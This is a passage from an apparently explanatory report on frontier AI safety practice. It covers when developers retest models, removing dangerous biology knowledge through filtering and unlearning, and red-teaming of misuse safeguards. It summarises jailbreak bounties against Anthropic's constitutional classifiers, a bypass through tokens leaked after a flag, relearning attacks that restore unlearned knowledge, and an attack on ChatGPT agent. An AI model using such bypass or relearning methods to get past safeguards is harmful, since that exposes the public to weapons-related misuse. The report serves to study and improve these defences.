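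Google treats all versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Under this definition, a developer that improves its models mostly through post-training could go a long time without releasing a "new" model, and would rely on the check for later versions.

In April 2025, OpenAI began timing its capability evaluations by releases instead of by increases in compute. It built automated tests that could keep up with frequent updates, and kept expert-led "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measure the right things. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the automated results and can recommend a deep dive, such as expert red-teaming or an assessment by an outside party. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so these rules may soon change.

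Some developers have published no triggers for repeating evaluations. When the institute compared eight companies in late 2025, it found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

### How long a fourfold increase takes

Whether a compute trigger comes before or after a six-month deadline depends on how fast effective compute grows. Suppose training compute grows 5 times a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 5 × 3 = 15 times a year. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year, an increase by a factor of *k* takes

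12 × ln *k* / ln *g* months.

If effective compute grows by a factor of 15 a year, a fourfold increase takes 12 × ln 4 / ln 15, or about 6.1 months. If algorithms improve by a factor of 6 a year instead of 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 30 a year and the fourfold increase takes about 4.9 months. Anthropic illustrates a slower case in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a ninefold increase overall.

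| Growth in effective compute per year | Twofold trigger | Fourfold trigger | Sixfold trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| 15 times | 3.1 months | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 30 times | 2.4 months | 4.9 months | 6.3 months |

If compute grew 15-fold a year, Anthropic's two 2024 triggers for repeating evaluations would be reached at almost the same time. The compute trigger would come first if growth were faster, and the time limit if it were slower.

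Both growth rates are uncertain. Companies don't always publish their training compute, so outsiders often have to estimate it from hardware and spending. Algorithmic progress is even harder to measure, because researchers have to estimate how much compute an older method would have needed to match a new one, and the answer depends on which task they pick. A method that makes a model much better at mathematics might do little for its performance in virology. The table is therefore better for comparing rules than for predicting dates.

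In practice, compute also increases in jumps. A developer that trains one large model a year would go through almost two fourfold increases in a single run. If it tested only at the end of the run, a compute trigger would give no earlier warning than a release trigger, so a compute trigger is only useful if evaluators also test unfinished versions of the model.

One clear advantage of a compute trigger is that it falls due sooner when progress speeds up. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the rate of AI progress. In the company's illustration, this would raise annual growth in effective compute from 9-fold to 81-fold. A fourfold increase would then take 3.8 months instead of 7.6, while a six-month time limit would not change.

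### The safety buffer

Developers test at intervals, but a model can cross a threshold at any time. A safety buffer is a margin between the capability level at which the developer acts and the level that would be dangerous. It is meant to keep the model from reaching the dangerous level between two tests.

Suppose Alder would cross its biology threshold at 60 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, its developer would prepare stronger safeguards once the model reached 10 units. Say the developer tests Alder just below 10 and so does nothing. The next test is due after a fourfold increase, at just under 40, which is still below the threshold. Without a buffer, Alder could pass a test at just below 60, and training could continue to nearly 240 before the next one.

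The buffer has to be larger than the interval between tests because training may continue while the evaluators work. Slower, more careful tests therefore need a larger buffer. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, Alder could go from 40 to about 55 during a six-week test, and to about 61, past the threshold, during an eight-week test.

This calculation assumes someone knows that Alder will become dangerous at 60 units, but in practice nobody does. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, but in October 2024 the company admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer. Its methods could not support confident predictions, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought this posed minimal risk because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but acknowledged that it might need proper quantitative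 predictions later.

The 2024 revision removed the number and instead required evaluators to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect a model's performance on the same tests. These estimates more accurately reflected how much evaluators knew, but they made the size of the margin harder for outsiders to check.

Google still uses a buffer. It sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main capability thresholds, which are meant to warn the company that a model may reach the main threshold before the next full assessment. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the main one. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

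Google can also respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold, if it judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the main threshold. Sometimes this will be the right decision, because a badly calibrated test can trigger an alert too early. But the people who make this judgment work for the company that wants to release the model, and if they raise the alert threshold each time a model reaches it, the buffer provides no protection.

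### Three days late

Anthropic's first policy allowed three months between evaluations. In the policy's first year, the company completed one round three days late. It disclosed the delay on 15 October 2024 in a review of its compliance with the policy, and said the extra days had let its teams refine their elicitation and produce better evaluations. It called the definition of the interval ambiguous, clarified it, and extended the limit to six months so that teams would not have to rush.

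The three days probably made no difference to anybody's safety, and Anthropic judged that all the shortfalls it found in its review posed minimal risk. The decision to double the interval matters more, and there are good arguments for and against it.

Anthropic argued mainly that the three-month schedule made teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. The same review disclosed missing elicitation techniques, which supports this argument, because a developer may learn less from two poor tests in six months than from one good test. The compute trigger also remained in force, so a large enough jump in performance would still have led to an earlier assessment.

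However, a three-day delay is weak evidence that Anthropic needed a three-month extension. If the tests took slightly too long, it could have allowed a short grace period, hired more evaluators, started earlier or set different intervals for different tests. The case for more time is much stronger for long expert exercises and laboratory studies than for automated question sets. Lengthening a deadline soon after missing it also gives outsiders less reason to trust the next one.

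The case against a six-month limit has become stronger since then. METR tracks progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. This length, called the task horizon, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. More recent estimates of the doubling time, including one that Anthropic published in June 2026, are about four months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in six months, compared with 1.8 at the older rate. It grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months, so a developer would now need to test about every three months to allow only about as much progress between tests as a six-month limit did at the older rate.

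Task horizons are measured mostly on software work, so they are a better guide to how often a company should retest cyber and AI research capabilities than to how fast a beginner's chances of succeeding at laboratory work improve with AI help. For biology, the best argument for retesting more often is that quick tests require few resources, but Anthropic later found that such tests had stopped being informative about biology.

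### From fixed triggers to Risk Reports

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole system with version 3.0 of its policy. It dropped the fourfold-compute trigger and the six-month limit on accumulated improvements, and promised recurring reports on all its models instead.

Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It includes every publicly available model and any internal model that Anthropic has found could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or from automating AI research than the models in an earlier report. At a minimum, the report must include any internal model that does large-scale research with full autonomy.

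Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than any model whose risks it has already analysed in public.

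If Anthropic had developed Birch and found in July that it was much better than Alder at AI research, it would have had to publish an analysis in August. If Birch had improved only in biology, Anthropic would not have had to publish anything until the October release, because the rule for internal models doesn't cover biological weapons. That limit makes sense for misuse by customers, who can't use an internal model, but less sense for theft, since a thief who took Birch in August would get all its biology skills.

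The 30 days also start when Anthropic reaches its finding, which may be some time after employees begin using the model. Outsiders can see when the analysis appears, but not when the 30 days began. However, in the next Risk Report, Anthropic must review its past decisions to use such models internally and assess whether they still seem reasonable.

Anthropic's six-month limit used to require a comprehensive assessment once enough improvements had built up, but it now requires a Risk Report, which need not include new tests. Anthropic has to give evaluation results for every model in scope, though it can analyse similar models together and does not commit to rerunning the evaluations each time. For an older model such as Alder, the report could repeat last year's biology scores. Anthropic also has to discuss the threats and the safeguards in place, so its staff would at least have a reason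 to ask whether those scores still hold.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

In its post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was either low or high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies finished too late to cover the newest models.

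This is a convincing argument against relying on a fixed score to settle what a model can do. Testing every three months instead of every six would not help much if every test gave the same unclear answer. The argument is weaker against deciding in advance when to test. A developer can commit to reassessing a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute and still let its experts choose the tests and interpret the results. Anthropic had worked this way since 2024, when it stopped specifying evaluations in advance and began requiring an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. The announcement gives no separate reason for dropping the compute trigger.

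The company's other reasons concern what happens after a test. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the research blog of the AI governance organisation GovAI, reports Anthropic's view that the old policy gave the company a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could have forced it to adopt very costly protections or even pause development. Reports may be more candid if describing a high risk doesn't automatically stop work.

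Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but they came to see it more positively. They value the reports because they assess overall risk, explain the company's reasons for going ahead and cover internal models, and they know of no other frontier company that does this in a structured way. Their main reservation is that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. The company chooses what to redact, and its policy requires independent review only in narrow circumstances.

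The blogger thezvi is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and lists the end of the effective-compute checkpoints among the losses. He argues that three to six months is a long time between reports when Anthropic releases a model about every two months, since up to three releases could fall in that gap. He also objects that the policy has no gate that a model must pass before release. He softened his criticism of the timing once he understood that the reports are in addition to the system cards and that a significantly stronger model needs its own analysis. In his view, the remaining problem is that readers have to trust Anthropic to decide what counts as a strong argument for safety.

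The analyses between reports address much of the complaint about timing, at least for a single large jump, but they may work less well for a series of small ones. Suppose Anthropic releases four models in a row, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. Under version 2.2, evaluators compared each model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment. The third new model would have 3.4 times the effective compute of that earlier model and the fourth 5.1 times, so the fourth would need a comprehensive assessment.

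Under its current policy, Anthropic compares a new model with all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, including in system cards. If each of the four gets such an analysis, Anthropic only has to compare the next model with the one just before it, so it might not count any of the four as "significantly more capable". System cards and the next Risk Report would still cover all four. But each analysis could be short and rely on the one before, when only a fresh and thorough assessment would show how much capabilities had increased overall. Google avoids this problem by comparing each version with the last one that had a full assessment.

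A fixed trigger is also easier to check. Because its policy had set a limit in months, Anthropic could report that it was three days late in 2024. Outsiders can still check whether a Risk Report appears within six months of the last one, but not whether Anthropic was right to decide that a model was not significantly more capable. The reports probably give the public a better account of the risk than the old triggers did. But Anthropic could have published them and also kept a compute trigger for its cheaper tests, so that those tests would be due sooner if progress sped up.

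## Removing dangerous knowledge and testing whether it is gone

If a capability evaluation shows that Alder could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer will usually add classifiers and other safeguards to block that use. The developer could instead try to remove the ability from the model. If that worked, someone who jailbroke Alder or stole a copy would get little help from it in making a weapon.

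Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or they can use unlearning, which alters a trained model to remove the knowledge. Some newer methods train the model on all the data and confine the dangerous knowledge to parameters that the developer can delete afterwards. With any of these methods, the hard part is finding out whether the removal worked, because a model that still has the knowledge but doesn't show it can score as low on a test as one that has lost it.

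### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter for potentially dangerous biology and trained language models from scratch with and without it. The filter had two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 biology documents. A simple text search then passed every training document that contained fewer than two of those terms, which was about 92% of them.

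2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and removed those it scored as dangerous.

Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed everything the text search flagged. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

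O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), released in 2024 and now the standard test in this field. Its biology section has four-option multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but close to weapons knowledge. Guessing should score 25%, but they found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format that never presents the options side by side. In the harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge outside biology showed no apparent decline.

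A cautious filter also removes a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that when this classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

Anthropic's experiment of the same month had a more modest result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of recognising text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate relied on a large model and cost too much to run on all the training data, so they used a small fine-tuned classifier that was nearly as accurate. Filtering reduced the model's WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Measured from the 25% that guessing would score, this is a drop of

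(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%,

with no significant loss on the harmless tests. But the unfiltered model was less than nine percentage points above chance to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence about a model as knowledgeable as Alder. Chen and colleagues also left open whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to keep knowledge of biology. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were filtered instead, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. These figures measure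 how ignorant the model is when training ends, and give little indication of how long it would stay ignorant if someone tried to teach it.

O'Brien and colleagues found that several commercial developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had published precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, but leaves detecting individual harms to future training runs.

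### Unlearning in a trained model

Filtering training data cannot remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. If Alder's evaluators discover after training that the model contains too much virology knowledge, the developer can try unlearning, which needs far less compute than training a new model.

The WMDP paper introduced both a benchmark and an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). The developer collects a "forget set" of texts on the unwanted subject and a "retain set" of ordinary texts, then trains the model a little further on both. This training aims to push the model's internal activity toward a random pattern, useless for answering questions, when it reads a forget text, and to leave that activity unchanged when it reads a retain text. Evaluators then test the model again on the unwanted subject and on ordinary material.

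An older method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training so that the model gets worse at predicting the forget texts. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that this can badly damage the model's general ability. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model is running, for example by editing its internal activity. These do less damage, but the knowledge may still be in the weights, and someone with a copy of the model could run it without the intervention.

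### Telling hidden knowledge from missing knowledge

Evaluators check whether unlearning has removed any knowledge by running a relearning test, fine-tuning the altered model to see how much of the ability comes back. But fine-tuning also teaches the model, so if evaluators retrain Alder on virology and it then answers virology questions, they may have put the knowledge back.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test that avoids this problem. Suppose Alder's developer has made it unlearn 100 facts, none of which helps anyone guess the others. Evaluators fine-tune the model on 80 of them and ask about the other 20. If Alder gets those right, they must still have been in the weights, because the fine-tuning can't have taught them. When Deeb and Roger applied such a test to the unlearning methods of the time, the models recovered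 88% of their accuracy before unlearning, so most of the knowledge had only become harder to reach.

They also found signs that some earlier tests had been too easy, because researchers had added new facts to a model by fine-tuning and then removed those same facts. Knowledge from the original training seems to be harder to remove, and a model like Alder would have learned its virology during that training.

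Newer methods resist relearning better, at least against small attacks. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model answered 26% of WMDP's biology questions correctly after ordinary unlearning, about the same as guessing. Fine-tuning on just 60 examples raised this to 63%. With the paper's hardened method, the same attack reached only 36%. Sixty examples are too few to teach much virology, so ordinary unlearning had probably left most of the knowledge in place. A determined attacker would use far more examples, so the hardened method still needs a more demanding test.

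A good score straight after unlearning can be a bad sign. In the relearning attacks in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the methods that looked best before the attack tended to let models recover the most forgotten knowledge after it. Gradient ascent was an exception that shows why evaluators should track general ability too. It had damaged a model so badly that the model's general accuracy was 26%. Fine-tuning raised this to 55%, and accuracy on the forgotten subject rose along with everything else, so the attack had partly repaired a broken model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares methods only at points where they have nearly the same score before the attack, so that different starting scores don't confuse the results. The model still recovered less knowledge with the paper's own addition.

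### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Unlearning is difficult partly because training spreads knowledge throughout a model. Shilov and colleagues tried to prevent this by reserving a small share of the parameters for one subject. When the model trained on text labelled as biology, only the reserved parameters changed. After training, the researchers set those parameters to zero.

This method works better than filtering when the classifier misses a document. A filter leaves a mislabelled biology article in the training data, and the whole model learns from it. With reserved parameters, most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on the subject still goes into the reserved part, apparently because that part already specialises in it. The method slowed the learning of everything else by 6%.

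*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to four subjects at once: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each subject had its own module, which the developer could switch on for trusted users or delete. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as training a separate model on filtered data. When half of the training data had no labels, deletion worked considerably better. The filtered models then predicted text on the unwanted subjects as well as a normal model that had completed 85% of its training, while the model with deleted modules did only as well as one that had completed 60%.

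Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens in their relearning test, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the ability. They also don't know how well the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used the method in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

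### How much teaching it takes

When filtering has kept the dangerous material out of a model's training data, an attacker has to train the model on that material from the beginning, so the useful measurement is how much training that takes.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text. Other researchers had usually undone post-training defences within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning more than ten times as long as the best alternatives in the study, including circuit breaking, which disrupts how a trained model processes harmful text.

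In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the filter would take at most the 10,000 steps, which would cost less than $100 in computing. Their own experiment used models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed all viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. They then fine-tuned the models on the missing sequences. For less than $80, even the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, matched its unfiltered counterpart on their main measures.

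Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make it slower to teach a model the removed knowledge. While training on filtered text, they periodically took a gradient ascent step on some of the removed medical documents, which pushed the model away from medicine as it learned everything else. An attacker then needed about 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to make the model predict medical papers as well as one trained on unfiltered text. That was still only 2.09 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the model's training data.

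| Study | Knowledge removed | Training needed to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology, from a model trained on Wikipedia | 13 million tokens after RMU; 85 to 92 million after filtering; 92 million after deleting reserved parameters |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.5 times as much after document filtering as after RMU; 13 times as much after token filtering |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 0.10 million tokens after filtering; 0.15 million after filtering and RMU; 2.09 million after filtering and suppression |
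| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | Up to 305 million tokens after filtering, as Maiwald and colleagues read the result |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | $47 to $79 of computing after filtering, for the largest model |

These figures are comparable only within a row. Filtering withstood 85 million tokens of further training in one study and 100,000 in another, because the studies removed different subjects, used different filters and had different standards for full recovery. Alder's developer couldn't use any of these figures as an estimate for Alder and would have to run its own test.

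It is also unclear how model size affects recovery. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for viral protein prediction. All of these experiments used models far smaller than frontier models.

### What scientists lose

A filter that works also makes Alder less helpful to legitimate scientists. When Chen and colleagues made their filter more aggressive, the main losses were in ordinary chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge, and their models became slightly worse at biology, the most closely related field, but kept their scores in other sciences.

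These losses look small, but the tests may understate them. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of harmless biology with school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP. Leaving them out is reasonable if the aim is to check for accidental damage. But virologists are the people most likely to miss the removed knowledge, and a test without virology questions can't measure how much they have lost.

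Roland and colleagues and Anthropic both acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate a dangerous skill from general knowledge if the two depend on the same facts. Deletable modules would at least let a vetted vaccine laboratory use the full model while the public used the reduced one, though the developer would have to decide who qualifies for the full model.

### Knowledge from documents and search

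A model can use a fact it doesn't remember if the fact is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the abstract of a particular paper. Their models trained on filtered data did well when the prompt included the abstract. Models with circuit breaking often failed even then, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

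If Alder's developer filters its training data and later connects Alder to a search engine, the filter may therefore protect much less than it did on the day of the test. O'Brien and colleagues argue, however, that if a model can find a passage by searching, its user could probably have found it too, so the model adds little. That argument is convincing for a single fact but less so for a project that requires finding, understanding and combining fifty papers, because a novice may have access to all of them and still need the model's help.

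A developer that keeps its model on its own servers could put the same weakness to use. It could train Alder without the dangerous material and give trusted users a version connected to a restricted library.

### Between the two cycles

Removing dangerous knowledge is a repair, since the developer changes the model because of what a test found or might find. Red-teaming the finished product, as is done after other repairs, is a poor way to check the removal, because a model that lacks the knowledge responds much like one that refuses to share it. Evaluators need to return to a capability evaluation, with refusals trained away and tools attached, and add a relearning test that matches the attackers they are worried about. Unless Alder falls short of the threshold in these tests, its developer needs safeguards as strong as if it had removed nothing.

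Unlearning is also easier to repeat before a release than filtering, because a developer can apply it to a finished model, test the model and try again. A developer that finds a gap in its filter after training has to train another model. It can reduce this risk by trying the filter on small models first, but the results may not carry over to larger ones.

Later training can also undo a removal by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, though the filtered models were unaffected. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an unlearned model on either cybersecurity or biology material could bring back forgotten knowledge in the other field. A developer that used unlearning to remove Alder's knowledge of virology, then trained Alder to find software flaws, would have reason to repeat the biology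 tests.

### After the weights are public

If removal fails in a model on the developer's servers, the developer can add a classifier, close accounts or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it can't do any of these things to downloaded copies. It can publish a corrected version, but anyone can keep using the old one. Open-weight release therefore ends the developer's repair cycle, even though later tests may still discover a danger.

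A model's lack of dangerous knowledge is one of the few protections that stay with its weights, so much of this research concerns open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering training data as a promising way to make these models harder to tamper with, although filtering is costly, makes errors and can reduce the quality of the data. OpenAI used filtering on gpt-oss. Developers of specialised biology models also rely on it, and they usually publish those models with open weights. Maiwald and colleagues give the example of Evo 2, whose training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

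Retraining costs less than $100 in computing, so the expense will not stop many attackers. They also need suitable training data and the skill to use it, though a novice could get the retrained model from someone more skilled. Filtering is therefore likely to protect best when the removed data is hard to get elsewhere, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to such data or to the models. Encouragingly for that approach, their models gained little ability on viral families whose sequences they had not seen. However, most of the relevant protein sequences are already public.

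For an open release, the relearning test has to allow for attacks that don't exist yet, because people will still be able to download today's weights when better fine-tuning methods appear. It is also the last test whose result the developer can act on, since developers can't recall released weights.

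## The safeguard cycle before release: attack, repair, retest

A developer that keeps Alder on its own servers can attack the safeguards, repair them and attack them again as many times as the release date allows. Most rounds improve the safeguards. But the last round is hard to interpret, because a developer that keeps testing until a red team finds nothing will probably get that result eventually, even if the safeguards are still too weak.

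### One round, step by step

The AI Security Institute divides a safeguard evaluation into five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards it plans to use, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan together are good enough. Attack and repair belong to the third step, but what they can show depends on the first two. The institute's full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template for developers.

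The institute suggests deriving the requirement from rules the developer already has. If Alder's usage policy forbids making biological weapons, the developer can use that rule to specify what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop. It might write that someone with an undergraduate science degree, one paid account and three months to try must not get detailed help with most steps toward a known weapon. A red team can test a requirement this specific, but not a promise that Alder is safe.

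Testers can't try every dangerous question either, so the developer picks a few that represent the steps of a weapons project. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Anthropic with ten such questions. More than 30 reports from attackers contained a successful answer to the easiest question, and only four contained one to the hardest. A different choice of ten could have made the same safeguards look much stronger or weaker. Sharma and colleagues recommend questions that a real attacker would need answered. The developer should also settle the list before the first attack, because if it later drops a question that attackers keep getting answered, it can no longer compare one round with the next.

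A developer testing its safeguards has to decide what counts as an answer. Anthropic collects answers from a helpful-only model and has a language model list their key points. It counts an attack as successful on a question if the attack draws out at least half as much detail as the helpful-only model gave.

Then the red team attacks the safeguards. The institute accepts several kinds of evidence, including attacks on the whole system or its individual parts, fixed sets of existing prompts, and automated attacks. Fixed sets are quick to rerun after every repair, while skilled people are slower but can study what the last repair changed and try something the developer didn't expect.

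The developer sorts the findings by how much harm each could do and how hard it was to find. Suppose Alder's red team reports three jailbreaks. One gets a partial answer to a single question after two hours. Another gets detailed answers to six of eight questions after 30 hours. The third gets answers to all eight, but they are too garbled for a novice to use. The 30-hour jailbreak needs repair most urgently.

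The developer shouldn't dismiss the garbled answers, though, because some jailbreaks damage a model's work much more than others. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured how two jailbreaks affected Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test. One reduced the score from 74.2% to 32.3%, but the other only to 49%. The researchers expect attackers to find new jailbreaks that preserve more of the model's ability.

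After the repairs, the red team attacks the safeguards again, and the developer either stops or starts another round. The decision to stop depends on how much risk the developer accepts. The developer can justify that decision in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example safety case.

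### What a developer can repair

The speeds in this table are rough estimates based on what each repair involves, not published figures.

| Safeguard | Repair | Speed | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Train the model further on what to refuse | Slow, because the model itself changes | All the safeguards together, and whether the model still does ordinary work well |
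| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | Move the score at which they block, or retrain them | Fast for a new cut-off, slower for retraining | Old attacks, new attacks and refusals of harmless requests |
| Product settings | Close a route by which text gets past the classifiers | Hours to days | That route and any similar ones |
| Account rules | Change which patterns lead to a review or a ban | Fast to write | Whether the rules catch a slow, careful attacker |
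| Access tiers | Move some abilities from public users to vetted ones | As long as the vetting takes | Who gets in, and what they can then do |

Refusal training is hard to patch. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues retrained models on successful attacks, but what the models learned did not reliably carry over to other settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code. A classifier is easier to repair because the developer can retrain it without changing the model it protects.

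Developers can fix a specific flaw very quickly. In summer 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent with an attack on the model itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

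Checking a repair usually takes much longer than making it. Alder's developer could lower a classifier's cut-off in an afternoon and rerun its fixed prompts overnight, but finding out whether skilled attackers could get around the change would take weeks of their time.

### Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has published unusually full results for several versions of one safeguard. Its researchers first wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The researchers then had a language model generate many harmless and harmful examples from the list, and trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway.

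The researchers built their prototype to withstand attack, but it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, and was expensive to run. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for flaws they find, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on it over two months (90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417).

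None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unprotected model gives. Nine reports contained more than six answers that met this standard. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report contained more than five, and the most successful participant got six across all their reports.

One report at first seemed to describe a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had flagged the answers, but the software around it still sent the user up to 128 more tokens after that. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the mistake.

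Sharma and colleagues also tested a tenth of the bounty's prompts on systems with different layers of protection. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on one trained to refuse. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The rate was probably low even without protection because attackers had reworded their questions so heavily that the model's answers revealed little.

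The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, since a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose that goal with novices in mind, who need reliable help with nearly every step. It makes less sense for a trained biologist stuck on two steps, who might have found some use in the nine reports with more than six partial answers. But Sharma and colleagues think many of the high scores came from exploiting the grading, and that those answers were much less useful than their scores suggested.

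The prototype refused too much to be practical, so the researchers expanded the list of permitted topics, adjusted the cut-offs and built the classifiers from a smaller model. The revised version, which covered only chemical weapons, increased the computing power needed by 23.7%. It also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Automated attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% against the same model without classifiers.

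The bounty's red teamers never attacked this version. Sharma and colleagues replayed some of the old bounty prompts against a related version, which also covered biological and nuclear weapons and refused about 1.74% of traffic. It blocked more of the prompts than the prototype had, but the researchers acknowledge that this result may not be representative because the attacks weren't designed to beat the new classifiers. At the end of January 2025, Anthropic had done two months of human testing on the prototype, which refused too much to release, but only automated testing on the practical version.

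A public challenge from 3 to 10 February helped to fill that gap. Anyone could try to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by the classifiers, to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

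Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, so the result describes one fixed system and is easier to interpret. But the jailbreak was easier to find than it would have been in real use, where the company could have spotted the persistent attackers and updated the classifiers. An automated grader also told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions out.

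The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% of those for one question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. Because a single success can decide a test like this, the company regraded the submissions of the two participants who had stopped one question short of success.

### The 2026 successor

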